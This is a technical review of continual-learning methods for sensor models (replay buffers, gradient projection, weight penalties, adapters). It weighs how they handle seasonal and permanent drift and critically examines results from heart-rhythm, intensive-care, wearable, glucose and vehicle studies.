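The main alternative to reservoir sampling is a ring buffer, which overwrites its oldest entry when full. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues gave each class its own ring buffer, so that every class had the same number of slots. Reservoir sampling worked best in their tests except when the store had room for fewer than three examples per class. With so little room, reservoir sampling often lost some classes entirely, and with one example per class on an image benchmark, it was 3.5 percentage points less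 accurate than one of the balanced stores. They suggest starting with a reservoir and switching to ring buffers when a class runs low.

Faults are often the rare class in sensor data. If one window in a thousand shows a fault, a reservoir of 1,000 windows will hold about one. A balanced store keeps more of them, but a model that sees faults in half of its replayed windows learns that faults are common and will raise too many alarms. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the replayed examples to restore the true proportions or adjusting the alarm threshold afterwards.

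Chaudhry and colleagues found that training repeatedly on even one stored example per class raised accuracy by 7% to 17% on four image benchmarks. They suggest that the new data, which keep changing, prevent the model from fitting the stored examples too closely. Larger stores helped more. In a reinforcement-learning test with 900 million frames, *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) found only slightly more forgetting with a store of 5 million frames than with one of 450 million.

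The software can also store the model's outputs alongside the examples. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, keep the raw scores that the model gave each class when the example arrived, and minimise

loss on new examples + α × average squared difference between stored and current scores

The constant α sets how strongly training preserves the model's old responses. Scores contain more information than a label. For example, they may show that a window labelled as atrial fibrillation also looked somewhat like a run of extra beats. But scores can also be wrong. If the deployed version was missing faults because of a sensor offset, replaying its scores would train the new version to miss them too. A second variant, DER++, reduces this risk by adding the true labels of the stored examples to the loss.

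### Gradient projection

Another family uses stored examples to check each update instead of training on them directly. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, describe gradient episodic memory (GEM), an earlier method that keeps a separate set of examples for each past task and requires that, for every one of them,

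loss on its stored examples after the update ≤ loss on them before the new task began

To enforce this, GEM compares the gradient on the new data with the gradient on each stored set. If their dot product is negative, the two gradients conflict, and the planned update would raise the loss on that set. GEM then replaces the new gradient with the closest one that conflicts with none of the stored sets. Every step requires calculating gradients on all stored examples and solving a small optimisation problem.

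Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, has a single constraint, which is that the average loss over all stored examples must not rise. If g is the gradient on the new data and r the gradient on a random batch of stored examples, and g · r is negative, A-GEM replaces g with

g − (g · r / r · r) r

For example, a model with two weights might have a gradient g = (3, 1) on the new data and r = (−1, 2) on the old data. Their dot product is −1, so an update using g would raise the old loss. A-GEM changes g to (2.8, 1.4), whose dot product with r is zero. Replay would use the average of the two gradients, (1, 1.5). The table gives the approximate effect of one step of size 0.1.

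| Method | Change in loss on new data | Change in loss on stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −1.00 | +0.10 |
| A-GEM | −0.98 | 0 |
| Replay | −0.45 | −0.20 |

A-GEM gives up almost none of the progress on the new data, but it only stops the old loss from rising, while replay lowers it. This may be why replay did better over many steps. On the same image benchmark, Chaudhry and colleagues (2019) found replay 1.7% more accurate than A-GEM with one stored example per class, and over 5% more accurate with 13. They concluded that methods that do not train on the stored examples underuse them.

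The guarantee in both GEM and A-GEM is approximate, covering only the stored examples and only steps small enough for the gradient to predict the change in loss. A-GEM can also let performance worsen in one condition if it improves enough in another. If an update lowers the loss on stored spring data by 0.3 and raises it on an equal amount of winter data by 0.2, A-GEM allows the update because the average loss falls, but GEM would not. For a safety-relevant system with only four seasons to protect, GEM's stricter rule may be worth the extra computation. A-GEM suits systems that must train quickly, and *Life-Long Multi-Task Learning of Adaptive Path Tracking Policy for Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) adopted it for that reason.

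### Penalties on changing important weights

A team that cannot keep any old recordings can instead penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the old data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, minimises

loss on new data + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the weights, Fᵢ measures how important weight i was for the old data, and λ sets the penalty's overall strength. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which is estimated by averaging squared gradients over the old data. Near the old solution, the Fisher information approximates the curvature of the old loss, or how sharply that loss rises as the weight moves away.

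In the one-weight example, with λ = 1, EWC minimises (w − 5)² + (F/2)(w − 2)². The minimum is where the derivative, 2(w − 5) + F(w − 2), equals zero:

w = (10 + 2F) / (2 + F)

A weight that mattered for winter (F = 4) settles at 3, close to its old value of 2, while one that hardly mattered (F = 0.1) settles at 4.86, almost at the value that best fits the summer data. A model with one weight of each kind can be used to compare EWC with a penalty that treats both weights alike.

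| Penalty | Important weight | Unimportant weight | Total loss, winter and summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning) | 5 | 5 | 18.45 |
| Same for both (F = 2) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 9.11 |
| EWC (F = 4 and F = 0.1) | 3 | 4.86 | 6.43 |

Here EWC gives exactly the same result as joint training, because the penalty equals the winter loss. In a real network, the penalty only approximates the loss on the old data. It treats each weight separately, although changes to several weights can cancel out or reinforce each other, and it becomes less accurate as the weights move further from the old solution.

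Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a new fixed order for each task. After fine-tuning, the network forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the study under the same title and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

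Synaptic intelligence uses a similar penalty but measures importance during training. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, keep a running total for each weight, ω, of how much its changes have lowered the loss. The software estimates each contribution by multiplying the weight's change by its gradient and reversing the sign. When training ends, it divides the total by the square of the distance Δ that the weight has moved:

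Ω = ω / (Δ² + ξ)

penalty = c × Σ Ωᵢ (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and c sets the penalty's strength. Suppose winter training moved the single weight from 0 to 2, which lowered the winter loss, 2(w − 2)², from 8 to 0. Then ω is 8, Δ² is 4 and Ω is 2. With c = 1, the penalty is 2(w − 2)², the same as EWC's with F = 4, so the weight again settles at 3. In practice, noisy gradients tend to make ω too large, and Zenke and colleagues usually had to set c below 1.

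A team can add EWC to a finished model as long as some of the old data still exist, so a hospital could calculate the importance values just before it deletes the recordings. But synaptic intelligence needs the running totals from the original training, so the team must choose it before training the first version.

On image benchmarks, Buzzega and colleagues found both penalties far less accurate than replaying stored outputs. They suggest that importance values from earlier tasks become unreliable as training continues. Some of their benchmarks used 20 successive tasks with shuffled or rotated images, so the gap may be smaller for a sensor model facing a few milder seasonal changes.

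### Learning without forgetting

A penalty can also apply to the model's outputs instead of its weights. In learning without forgetting, which Li and Hoiem (2016) introduced in a paper of that name, the software first runs the new inputs through the old model and records its outputs. It then trains on

loss on new labels + λ × loss on the recorded outputs

The second term is smallest when the new model gives the same outputs as the old one. Li and Hoiem also soften the probabilities so that unlikely classes count for more. They take the square root of each probability and rescale the results to add up to 1, which turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25.

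The method stores no old data and takes only slightly longer to train than fine-tuning. But it can preserve only the behaviour that the old model shows on the new inputs. The old model's responses to summer drives show little about how it handles frost, so an update trained on summer drives may still lose that skill. Li and Hoiem also acknowledge that performance may suffer when the old and new inputs are very different.

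Sensor drift raises a further problem because the new labels and the old model's recorded outputs can conflict. Li and Hoiem were adding new tasks, each with its own outputs, so the two applied to different parts of the model. When a battery ages, both apply to the same output. If the correct range is now 180 km and the old model predicts 200 km, a model trained with equal weight on both squared errors will predict 190 km. The method therefore makes more sense for adding a function than for correcting an existing one. For example, *Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks in Physiological Signal Data* (Li, Li and Yuan, 2024) describes a heartbeat classifier by Ammour and colleagues that uses the method to learn new sets of classes.

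### Separate weights for each condition

The surest way to prevent forgetting is to freeze the old weights and add new ones. Progressive neural networks add a new sub-network for each task, so the model keeps growing, and each new sub-network needs enough data to train from scratch. Buzzega and colleagues found that progressive networks were the most accurate of the methods without replay, but were less accurate than replay, which used much less memory.

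Adapters are small sets of trainable weights that engineers insert into a network whose other weights stay frozen. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. Giving each output its own multiplier and offset for winter adds only 512 numbers, less than 1% as many. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used such multipliers and offsets for each of ten video games, together with EWC on the shared weights. If engineers later change the shared weights, for instance after replacing a sensor, they have to check or retrain every adapter, because each was trained to work with the old weights.

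The software also has to choose the right module at run time. Li and colleagues describe a system that has an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its inputs) for each condition and uses these to direct each new input to the appropriate module. The heartbeat classifier by Ammour and colleagues compares the input with stored prototypes. In the video-game study, a recognition model identified the game, and telling the agent which game it was playing improved its total score only modestly. Sensor conditions may be harder to tell apart than video games, which look very different from one another, because a cold day in October and a mild one in January may produce almost the same signals.

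Choosing the wrong module can also hide a fault. Suppose an engine overheats in January, and the software picks the module whose training data look most like the current readings. It may pick the summer module, for which those temperatures are normal. Choosing by outdoor temperature avoids this, because the fault does not affect the outdoor sensor. In general, the choice should not depend on the signal being checked for faults.

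### Seasonal drift: keep examples from every season

For seasonal drift, which examples are stored matters more than the exact replay method. Suppose a wearable saves one labelled window an hour and has room for 1,200. A ring buffer then covers 50 days, so in mid-August its oldest window dates from late June. An update then would train only on summer data, with no winter examples to help the model retain what it learned in that season.

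After one year, a reservoir of the same size would hold about 300 windows from each season. But it gives every year equal weight, so after five years only about 60 of its windows would come from the latest winter, and 80% of the reservoir would be more than a year old. If the wearer has become fitter or the sensor has aged, much of that data may be out of date.

A season-balanced buffer reserves 300 slots for each season and gradually replaces last winter's windows with this winter's. The software should not clear last winter's windows on 1 December, because the first few days of winter may be mild. For a vehicle, temperature bands often work better than calendar seasons. A band reserved for frost keeps its older examples through a winter without frost.

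*Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) uses a related design for text, with a ring buffer for recent data and a reservoir for the long term. Each training step draws a fixed share of its replayed examples from each store. The software draws them before storing the current batch, so they never include that batch. For a sensor model, the long-term store could be the season-balanced one.

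Slow seasonal change also affects the choice of method. According to Buzzega and colleagues, GEM, learning without forgetting and both penalties need to know when one task ends and the next begins, because they save the old examples, outputs or weights at that point, while plain replay and A-GEM don't need to know. Seasons change gradually, so a team that uses EWC has to mark the boundary with a chosen date or event, such as each new release.

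### Permanent drift: replace examples that are out of date

After permanent drift, the same protection can stop the model from learning the right answer. Suppose a garage fits a new engine-temperature sensor that reads 5 degrees low. A reading of 98, which used to be below the alarm level of 100, now means a true temperature of 103. Replay would keep training the model to classify 98 as safe, and A-GEM would block part of the necessary correction because it raises the error on the stored examples. In the one-weight example, EWC would leave the weight at 3 when the right value is now 5. Reducing λ to 0.1 would move the weight to 4.5, but if the old conditions will never return, the team should remove the penalty.

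Reservoir sampling replaces outdated examples very slowly. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) calculate that when one of K equally common classes drifts and N new examples of it arrive, the reservoir replaces only about N/K outdated examples. With ten classes, 1,000 slots and 100 new examples, that is 10 of the 100 outdated examples. Even this estimate is too high, because it assumes that every new example enters the reservoir. If the reservoir has already processed 100,000 examples, only about one of the 100 new ones will enter, and it will probably overwrite an example of another class.

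Adaptive Memory Realignment (AMR) replaces the outdated examples deliberately. For each class that appears again in new labelled data, it works as follows:

1. Calculate how uncertain a fixed, pre-trained network is about each stored example and each new example of the class.
2. Compare the two sets of uncertainty values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
3. If they differ significantly, delete all stored examples of that class.
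4. Fill the empty slots with new examples of the class, then continue training with replay.

Ashrafee and colleagues tested AMR only on images. In the main tests, they created drift by rearranging images from classes the model had already learned. They compared AMR with leaving the store unchanged and with full relearning, which trains on a complete new set of labelled examples. The table gives the average accuracy of plain replay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

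| | Store of 500 images | Store of 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 34.4% | 66.2% |
| Two drifts, store left alone | 29.3% | 36.1% |
| Two drifts, AMR | 49.3% | 65.3% |
| Two drifts, full relearning | 46.9% | 63.2% |
| New labels per class, AMR | 125 | 1,250 |
| New labels per class, full relearning | 5,000 | 5,000 |

AMR matched full relearning here with a quarter of the labels or fewer. The paper describes the reduction as "orders of magnitude", but it was only fourfold with the larger store, which gave much better accuracy. Drift also lowered accuracy more with the larger store, by 30 percentage points instead of 5. Ashrafee and colleagues suspect that a model with a large store relies more on outdated examples. However, the model with the small store had less accuracy to lose and still ended up less accurate, so this result is not a reason to keep fewer examples.

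Part of AMR's benefit probably comes from the extra labels rather than from deleting old examples. With the small store, AMR was 15 points more accurate after two drifts than replay was without any drift, so it must have done more than repair the damage. In a test on real photographs from 2004 to 2014, AMR also gained more than drift had taken away. Natural drift lowered the accuracy of plain replay by only 0.7 points, from 45.0% to 44.3%, but AMR reached 51.5%. A test that gave plain replay the same new labels and let it keep the old examples would separate the two effects.

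Gradual drift was also harder to detect. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected only about half of the changes in the real photographs, so the researchers had to switch to MMD, which detected nearly all of them. AMR also sometimes reduced accuracy. On a benchmark with 200 classes and a store of only 500 images, it lowered the accuracy of one replay method from 10.7% to 7.3%.

AMR would be the wrong method for seasonal drift because it would detect the arrival of spring as drift and delete the winter examples that the model will need again in December. Engineers therefore have to establish that a change is permanent before they let software delete the stored examples.

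Even after a sensor replacement, correcting the stored windows is often better than deleting them all, which leaves the model without winter data until the next winter. If the old and new sensors run side by side for a few days and the new one reads 5 degrees lower throughout, the software can subtract 5 degrees from every stored reading and keep the labels. If tests show an aged battery has lost a tenth of its capacity, engineers can reduce the stored range labels by about a tenth and check the result against a few new drives. When they can't estimate a correction, they should delete the affected examples.

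### Storage, privacy and on-board computing

The table compares the methods for an illustrative heart-rhythm model with 100,000 weights of 4 bytes each. Each ten-second ECG window contains 2,500 numbers of 2 bytes each. The memory figures give the extra memory each method needs during an update, beyond that used by the model and the new data.

| Method | What it keeps | Memory | Extra work in training | What has to be true |
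|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1,000 labelled windows | 5.0 MB | Twice as many examples per step, if half are old | Stored labels are still correct |
| A-GEM | 1,000 labelled windows and one gradient | 5.4 MB | A second gradient at each step | Stored labels are still correct |
| EWC | Old weights and their importance | 0.8 MB | One pass over the old data before deletion | A good new solution lies near the old one |
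| Synaptic intelligence | Old weights, their importance and running totals | 1.2 MB | A small calculation per weight at each step | A good new solution lies near the old one |
| Learning without forgetting | A frozen copy of the old model | 0.4 MB | One run of the old model per new example | New inputs resemble the old ones |
| Adapters for four seasons | Four modules of 3,000 weights | 0.05 MB | Little, since most weights are frozen | The software can recognise the season |

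A server can easily hold 5 MB, so storage is rarely a reason to avoid replay for one wearer or one car. A small device with only a few megabytes in total would have to keep fewer windows, perhaps 100, or compress them. Replay needs less storage relative to EWC as the model grows. With ten million weights, EWC would need 80 MB, while the 1,000 windows would still take up 5 MB.

Privacy rules can determine the choice of method even when memory is not a constraint. Li and colleagues warn that storing ECG recordings for replay may raise concerns about patient privacy. Keeping the recordings on the wearer's device reduces the risk but limits training to one person's data. Generative replay instead uses a second model to produce artificial examples of past data. If that model rarely produces a dangerous rhythm, the updated classifier may lose the ability to detect it. Methods that keep only weights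 avoid storing recordings, but the weights still reflect the patients in the training data. If a patient asks a hospital to delete their data, deleting the stored recordings does not undo their effect on the model.

Industrial systems also need a rule for deleting old data. The method in *Replay-Driven Continual Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things* (Sen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2023) lets engineers set what share of the old machine data to replay and when to delete the rest. Deletion has to come after any step that needs the full data, such as calculating EWC's importance values or choosing examples of rare faults.

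Computing power limits on-board training more than memory does. The slower processor in the electric-car study by Bhatnagar and colleagues could not finish a training step before the next one-second forecast, and adding one stored example to each new one would roughly double the time. The car can instead save labelled windows during the trip and train while parked and charging, or send them to a server if privacy rules allow.

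## What continual learning has achieved on sensor data

Most experiments on these methods used images or video games. Fewer have used heart signals, body movement or vehicle data, and their results depend on what changes between rounds of training. Replay came close to joint training when each round brought a new person. When the seasons changed instead, it recovered much less of the lost accuracy, mainly because forgetting had not caused the loss.

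### The score table

Researchers usually divide the data into batches called tasks, such as one per season, hospital or wearer, and train the model on them one after another. After each task, they test the model on held-out data from every task. R(i,j) is the score on task j after training on task i. The illustrative table below shows these scores for a model that learns three seasons in turn.

| Last season trained on | Score on winter | Score on spring | Score on summer |
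|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Spring | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Summer | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The final average is the mean of the last row. For T tasks,

final average = (1/T) × sum of R(T,j) over all tasks

which is 0.83 here. Backward transfer is the average change in performance on earlier tasks between the moment each was learned and the end of training:

backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × sum of [R(T,j) − R(j,j)] over all tasks except the last

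The winter score fell from 0.90 to 0.78 and the spring score from 0.88 to 0.85, so backward transfer is (−0.12 − 0.03)/2 = −0.075. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value means that later training improved the model on earlier tasks.

Like the stability measure, backward transfer doesn't reflect how well the model first learned each task. If the model were frozen after winter, every row would match the first. Its backward transfer would be 0, which looks perfect, but its final average would be only 0.73.

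The diagonal of the table fills this gap. It holds the score on each task just after the model learned it, and its mean, which I'll call the learning average, is 0.88 in the example. The three numbers are linked:

final average = learning average + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer

In the example, 0.83 = 0.88 − (2/3) × 0.075. Readers can therefore calculate the learning average when a paper reports only the final average and backward transfer. Distinguishing a model that forgot from one that never learned is useful because replay and weight penalties mainly address forgetting.

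### Heart rhythms and intensive care across the seasons

Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton (2021) ran an early seasonal test of continual learning in *A clinical deep learning framework for continually learning from cardiac signals*. They knew of no earlier continual-learning system for physiological signals. Their replay method, CLOPS, stores the ECGs that were easiest for the model, then replays the stored ones for which its predictions are now least certain. It could store up to a quarter of the training data, which is a large share.

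The seasonal test used ECGs from 10,646 patients, divided by date into three periods, to train a network to distinguish four groups of heart rhythm. It compared CLOPS with fine-tuning, joint training and maximally interfered retrieval (MIR), an existing method that replays the stored examples whose predictions the next update is most likely to worsen. Scores are AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column uses the formula above.

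| Method | Final average | Backward transfer | Learning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.971 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.824 | −0.020 | 0.837 |
| MIR | 0.856 | −0.007 | 0.861 |
| CLOPS | 0.834 | −0.018 | 0.846 |

Fine-tuning scores 0.147 below joint training, and forgetting accounts for only about 0.013 of that gap (two-thirds of 0.020). The other 0.134 is a shortfall in the learning average, so the model had not learned some of the data well even right after training on them.

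The learning curves suggest that the third period was hard to learn. The fine-tuned model scored about 0.50 on it before training on it, no better than guessing, and only about 0.62 after 20 passes through the data. CLOPS kept its scores on the first two periods above 0.90 while training on the third, but its final average was 0.834, so its score on the third cannot have been much above 0.70.

The time of year alone seems unlikely to have caused this, because the four rhythm groups were the same throughout and atrial fibrillation should not look different in another month. The third period may have had a different mix of rhythms, or its recordings may have been processed differently. Joint training worked on all three periods, so the recordings contained enough information to tell the rhythms apart. Training longer on the third period would be a sensible first step.

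The storage rule in CLOPS brought no clear benefit here either. When Kiyasseh and colleagues replaced it with a simpler rule based on each example's loss, the seasonal score rose from 0.834 to 0.844, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

A year later, a study of intensive-care records found very different results. In *Continual learning of longitudinal health records*, Armstrong and Clifton trained networks to predict from 48 hours of hourly measurements whether a patient would die in hospital. They scored the networks by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of deaths and the percentage of survivors classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. Each season was a separate task, and the four seasons came in random order. The table shows the final average scores for a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (LSTM) and a plain feed-forward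 network (MLP).

| Method | CNN | LSTM | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 64.1% | 65.9% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 67.2% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| EWC | 66.4% | 66.9% | 68.0% |
| Learning without forgetting | 67.1% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| A-GEM | 68.4% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Replay | 65.9% | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| GEM | 60.1% | 60.1% | 63.7% |

Fine-tuning did as well as most of the methods that protect against forgetting, and slightly better than joint training. Plain replay and GEM did worse, although they could store data from 256 patients per season, about 5% of the training data. Most differences among the better methods are within the confidence intervals, which reach about 2 percentage points either way. The transformer, a fourth network type, scored between 50% and 56% with every method.

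The low score for joint training is probably due more to the set-up than to seasons. Armstrong and Clifton chose general settings such as the learning rate and network size to suit fine-tuning, then used them for every other method. Joint training also scored 6 to 8 points below fine-tuning when they split patients by ethnicity instead of season, so the pattern isn't specific to seasons.

### Why the two seasonal results differ

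The ECG study found a large gap between fine-tuning and joint training, and the intensive-care study found none. This is partly because performance had further to fall in the ECG study, where joint training classified heart rhythms almost perfectly. Predicting death from vital signs was hard for every model, and a model that starts at 66% can drop only 16 points before it is no better than guessing, which gives 50%.

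The results also depend on how each study defined its periods. The ECG periods were three blocks of dates, apparently always learned in the same order, so one difficult block at the end could lower the score in every run. Any one-off change at the hospital during those months would also look seasonal. The intensive-care study grouped admissions under four season labels. If those labels pool several years, as seems likely, a one-off change in equipment or practice is spread over more than one task and partly cancels out. The seasons were also learned in random order, so summer may have followed winter directly, and the study did not reproduce the gradual passage of a year.

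The studies also use different baselines. A poorly tuned joint model makes fine-tuning look good by comparison, and I suspect a better-tuned one would have restored some of the gap between the two in the intensive-care study.

The two studies agree more closely about forgetting than their headline numbers suggest. Fine-tuning lost only 0.020 per earlier period on the ECGs, and methods designed to limit forgetting had almost no advantage over it on the intensive-care records. Forgetting tends to be mild when the set of possible answers stays the same, as it did all year in both studies. Neither result gives a team much reason to add a complicated method just to keep a model reliable as the seasons change.

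### New hospitals

Moving between institutions did cause forgetting. Kiyasseh and colleagues trained a model on three public ECG datasets, one after another: the hospital recordings from the seasonal test, 8,528 short single-lead recordings, and chest-patch recordings from 292 patients. Joint training scored 0.825, fine-tuning 0.589, MIR 0.631 and CLOPS 0.664.

Backward transfer for fine-tuning was −0.203, ten times as bad as in the test across seasons. By the same calculation as before, forgetting accounts for 0.135 of the 0.236 gap to joint training, a little over half. CLOPS almost halved the forgetting, with a backward transfer of −0.110, but still ended 0.161 behind joint training. The three datasets differ in both recording device and list of diagnoses, so this test is harder than an ordinary move between hospitals.

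Armstrong and Clifton tried a much longer sequence of up to 35 American hospitals. After the last hospital, the three working network types had the following balanced accuracy.

| Method | CNN | LSTM | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 56.0% | 56.9% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 52.2% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| EWC | 51.9% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Replay | 52.8% | 52.9% | 52.7% |
| A-GEM | 52.2% | 52.5% | 52.9% |
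| GEM | 54.0% | 55.5% | 58.1% |

The paper concludes that only replay-based methods performed stably over many hospitals. Its final scores support this for GEM, but plain replay and A-GEM ended within a percentage point of fine-tuning. Both had little stored data to draw on, with 256 patients per hospital, or about 0.5% of the data. GEM stored the same amount but did better, perhaps because it limits forgetting for each hospital separately, while A-GEM limits only the average. This stricter constraint may also have lowered GEM's scores across the seasons, where there was little forgetting to prevent.

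Even joint training scored only 6 or 7 points better than guessing after 35 hospitals, though it had reached about 62% after 14. So the scores are low mostly because the prediction task became harder or the model trained too little. Forgetting lowered scores by about 4 points. None of these models is suitable for hospital use, with or without continual learning.

### New wearers

Since those early studies, much of the work on body signals has treated each new person as a task. Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition*, trained a network on one wearer after another to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensors. Every method started from the same network, already trained on data from 51 other people. The table gives the final average accuracy over all wearers in four datasets, averaged over ten random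 orders.

| Method | PAMAP2, 8 people | DSA, 8 people | UCI-HAR, 30 people | RealWorld, 15 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 56.7% | 68.7% | 75.6% | 51.4% |
| EWC | 66.2% | 68.5% | 76.2% | 56.4% |
| Learning without forgetting | 64.8% | 69.8% | 74.7% | 55.2% |
| Frozen network, trainable last layer | 76.5% | 75.7% | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| Frozen network with gates | 77.7% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 65.6% |
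| DER++ (replay with stored outputs) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Upper bound, no forgetting | 92.8% | 97.4% | 94.1% | 79.9% |

Forgetting caused the fine-tuned network's low final score on PAMAP2. The network averaged 96.5% on each person just after learning that person, but 56.7% by the end. The replay method DER++ averaged almost the same just after learning, 95.4%, and kept most of it. Replay recovered much more here than in the seasonal ECG test because the ECG scores were already low just after learning.

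The paper proposes gates, which are small trainable modules that multiply each of the frozen network's internal signals by a number between 0 and 1. They beat every other method that stores no data, but most of that gain came from freezing the network. On PAMAP2, freezing raised accuracy by about 20 points, and the gates added another 1.2. For a team that can't store recordings, a frozen network with a trainable last layer is a good first option because it takes very little work.

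Storing recordings added another 10 to 15 points. DER++ kept 500 windows, which took up 2 to 17 MB depending on the dataset. Azghan and colleagues recommend the gates where storage is tight or privacy rules forbid keeping raw movement data, and replay elsewhere. Combining the two gave 84.3% on PAMAP2, which they call competitive, but it is 6 points worse than DER++ alone.

The order in which people were presented strongly affected fine-tuning. Its accuracy on PAMAP2 had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across orders, compared with 1.6 for DER++. Testing only one order could easily show a difference between methods that another order would reverse.

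The scores may all be somewhat too high. Neighbouring windows overlapped by half, and the researchers used 80% of each person's windows for training and 20% for testing. If they split the windows at random, many test windows would share half their readings with a training window. This would inflate every score, so it matters less for comparing methods than for predicting how well a wristband would work a month later.

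Adapting a model to a new wearer is also a different problem from adapting it to changes in the same wearer. A fitness band shared by a household needs a model that stays accurate for every member. If only one person wears the band, nobody is harmed when the model becomes less accurate for the people in its training data.

### New drivers

In *Continual Learning for Behavior-Based Driver Identification*, Fanan, Dalle Pezze and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that replay had a similar advantage on car data. Their model uses 51 signals, such as steering and braking, to recognise who is driving, which could help detect theft. Ten people each drove the same car on two round trips, for a total of about 23 hours. In separate tests, the researchers introduced the drivers to the model in pairs, one at a time, and in a more realistic sequence where each task contained two trips by new or familiar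 drivers.

| Method | Two new drivers per task | One new driver per task | Two new trips per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 24.6% | 10.9% | 19.2% |
| EWC | 24.7% | 10.9% | 19.1% |
| Learning without forgetting | 24.8% | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Replay | 90.5% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| DER++ | 91.0% | 87.0% | 88.9% |
| SmooDER | 97.9% | 95.5% | 98.2% |

When drivers were added one at a time, fine-tuning ended near 10% accuracy, the score a model would get by always naming the latest driver. Fine-tuning fails in the same way on handwritten digits. EWC and Learning without Forgetting made practically no difference. Replay with a store of 1,000 windows, about 9% of the training data, improved accuracy.

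Averaged over the three sequences, DER++ trailed joint training by 10.4 percentage points and SmooDER by 2.2. SmooDER differs from DER++ only in that it averages the model's outputs over the last six windows before identifying the driver. This works because drivers rarely change from one minute to the next.

This averaging corrects isolated mistakes but doesn't restore anything the model has forgotten. In the two-trip sequence, SmooDER beat a model that was retrained on all past data after every task, 98.2% to 97.4%. The retrained model had no averaging, and would probably have improved with it too. SmooDER's 2-point gap is therefore a fair measure of how well the whole system works, but it overstates how well the memory works.

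Averaging takes little computation and is worth copying where the true state changes slowly. It can delay recognition of a new driver by up to 36 seconds. That delay is harmless when checking for a thief, but a heart monitor that averaged over the same time could miss a short run of a dangerous rhythm.

### Glucose from pulse signals

*Dynamic Incremental Learning for Non-invasive Blood Glucose Estimation from Wearable Physiological Signals* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gains on a body signal. The team collected optical pulse recordings and finger-prick glucose values from 183 people over 285 days, and tested each model on people whose data it had not trained on. A model without continual learning had an average error of 1.82 mmol/L (33 mg/dL). Replay with gradient projection cut the error to 1.14 mmol/L, and the complete method, which also uses unlabelled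 recordings and groups similar signals into tasks, reduced it to 0.64 mmol/L.

This improvement may have little to do with drift. The tasks were five or six clusters that software found in the pulse signals, and they were unrelated to recording dates. The dataset contains 5,224 four-second windows, with ten cut from each 40-second recording. That makes about 520 recordings, or roughly three per person over more than nine months, which is too few to show how one person's signal changes.

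The static model did worst, with an error 60% higher than the basic continual learner's, whereas in most studies a model trained on all the data at once sets the upper limit on performance. A static model trained on the same labelled data with equal care should not do that much worse, so some of the gain may come from other differences in training.

Zhang and colleagues checked for change over time by comparing recordings from early, middle and late in the collection period, and found average errors of 0.63, 0.65 and 0.66 mmol/L. These similar errors are weak evidence that the model can handle drift. The researchers split the data by person, not by date, so the model had probably seen other people's recordings from all three periods during training. Training on the early recordings and testing on the late ones would have tested drift directly.

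The average also understates the error at high glucose values, where accuracy matters a great deal. For values of 10 mmol/L or more, the error was 1.18 mmol/L, about twice the error for lower values. The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept and call for prospective studies.

### Wet roads and unfamiliar junctions

Changes in road conditions resemble seasonal drift more than new drivers do, because a wet road dries and later gets wet again. In his doctoral thesis, *An Optimal Knowledge Retention Framework for Continual Learning in Data Stream Scenarios*, Hosseinzadeh (2025) trained a network to estimate the forward speed of an electric Chevrolet Equinox from its wheel speeds, accelerations, turning rate and steering angle. The first training set contained 22 manoeuvres on dry roads. The network then estimated speed poorly in parts of a manoeuvre on a wet road, so he updated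 it with that recording.

| Update method | Training time | Average error on the wet manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data | 78.2 s | 0.57 km/h |
| Fine-tuning | 2.9 s | 0.49 km/h |
| Synaptic intelligence | 3.5 s | 0.53 km/h |
| A-GEM, randomly chosen memory | 5.3 s | 0.55 km/h |
| A-GEM, memory chosen at change points | 6.5 s | 0.55 km/h |

The last row shows the thesis's own method, which stores the moments when the car's speed starts to change in a new way. It took a twelfth as long as full retraining, and its errors on the dry-road manoeuvres stayed comparable. Fine-tuning fitted the wet manoeuvre best, but the model lost a significant part of what it had learned on dry roads.

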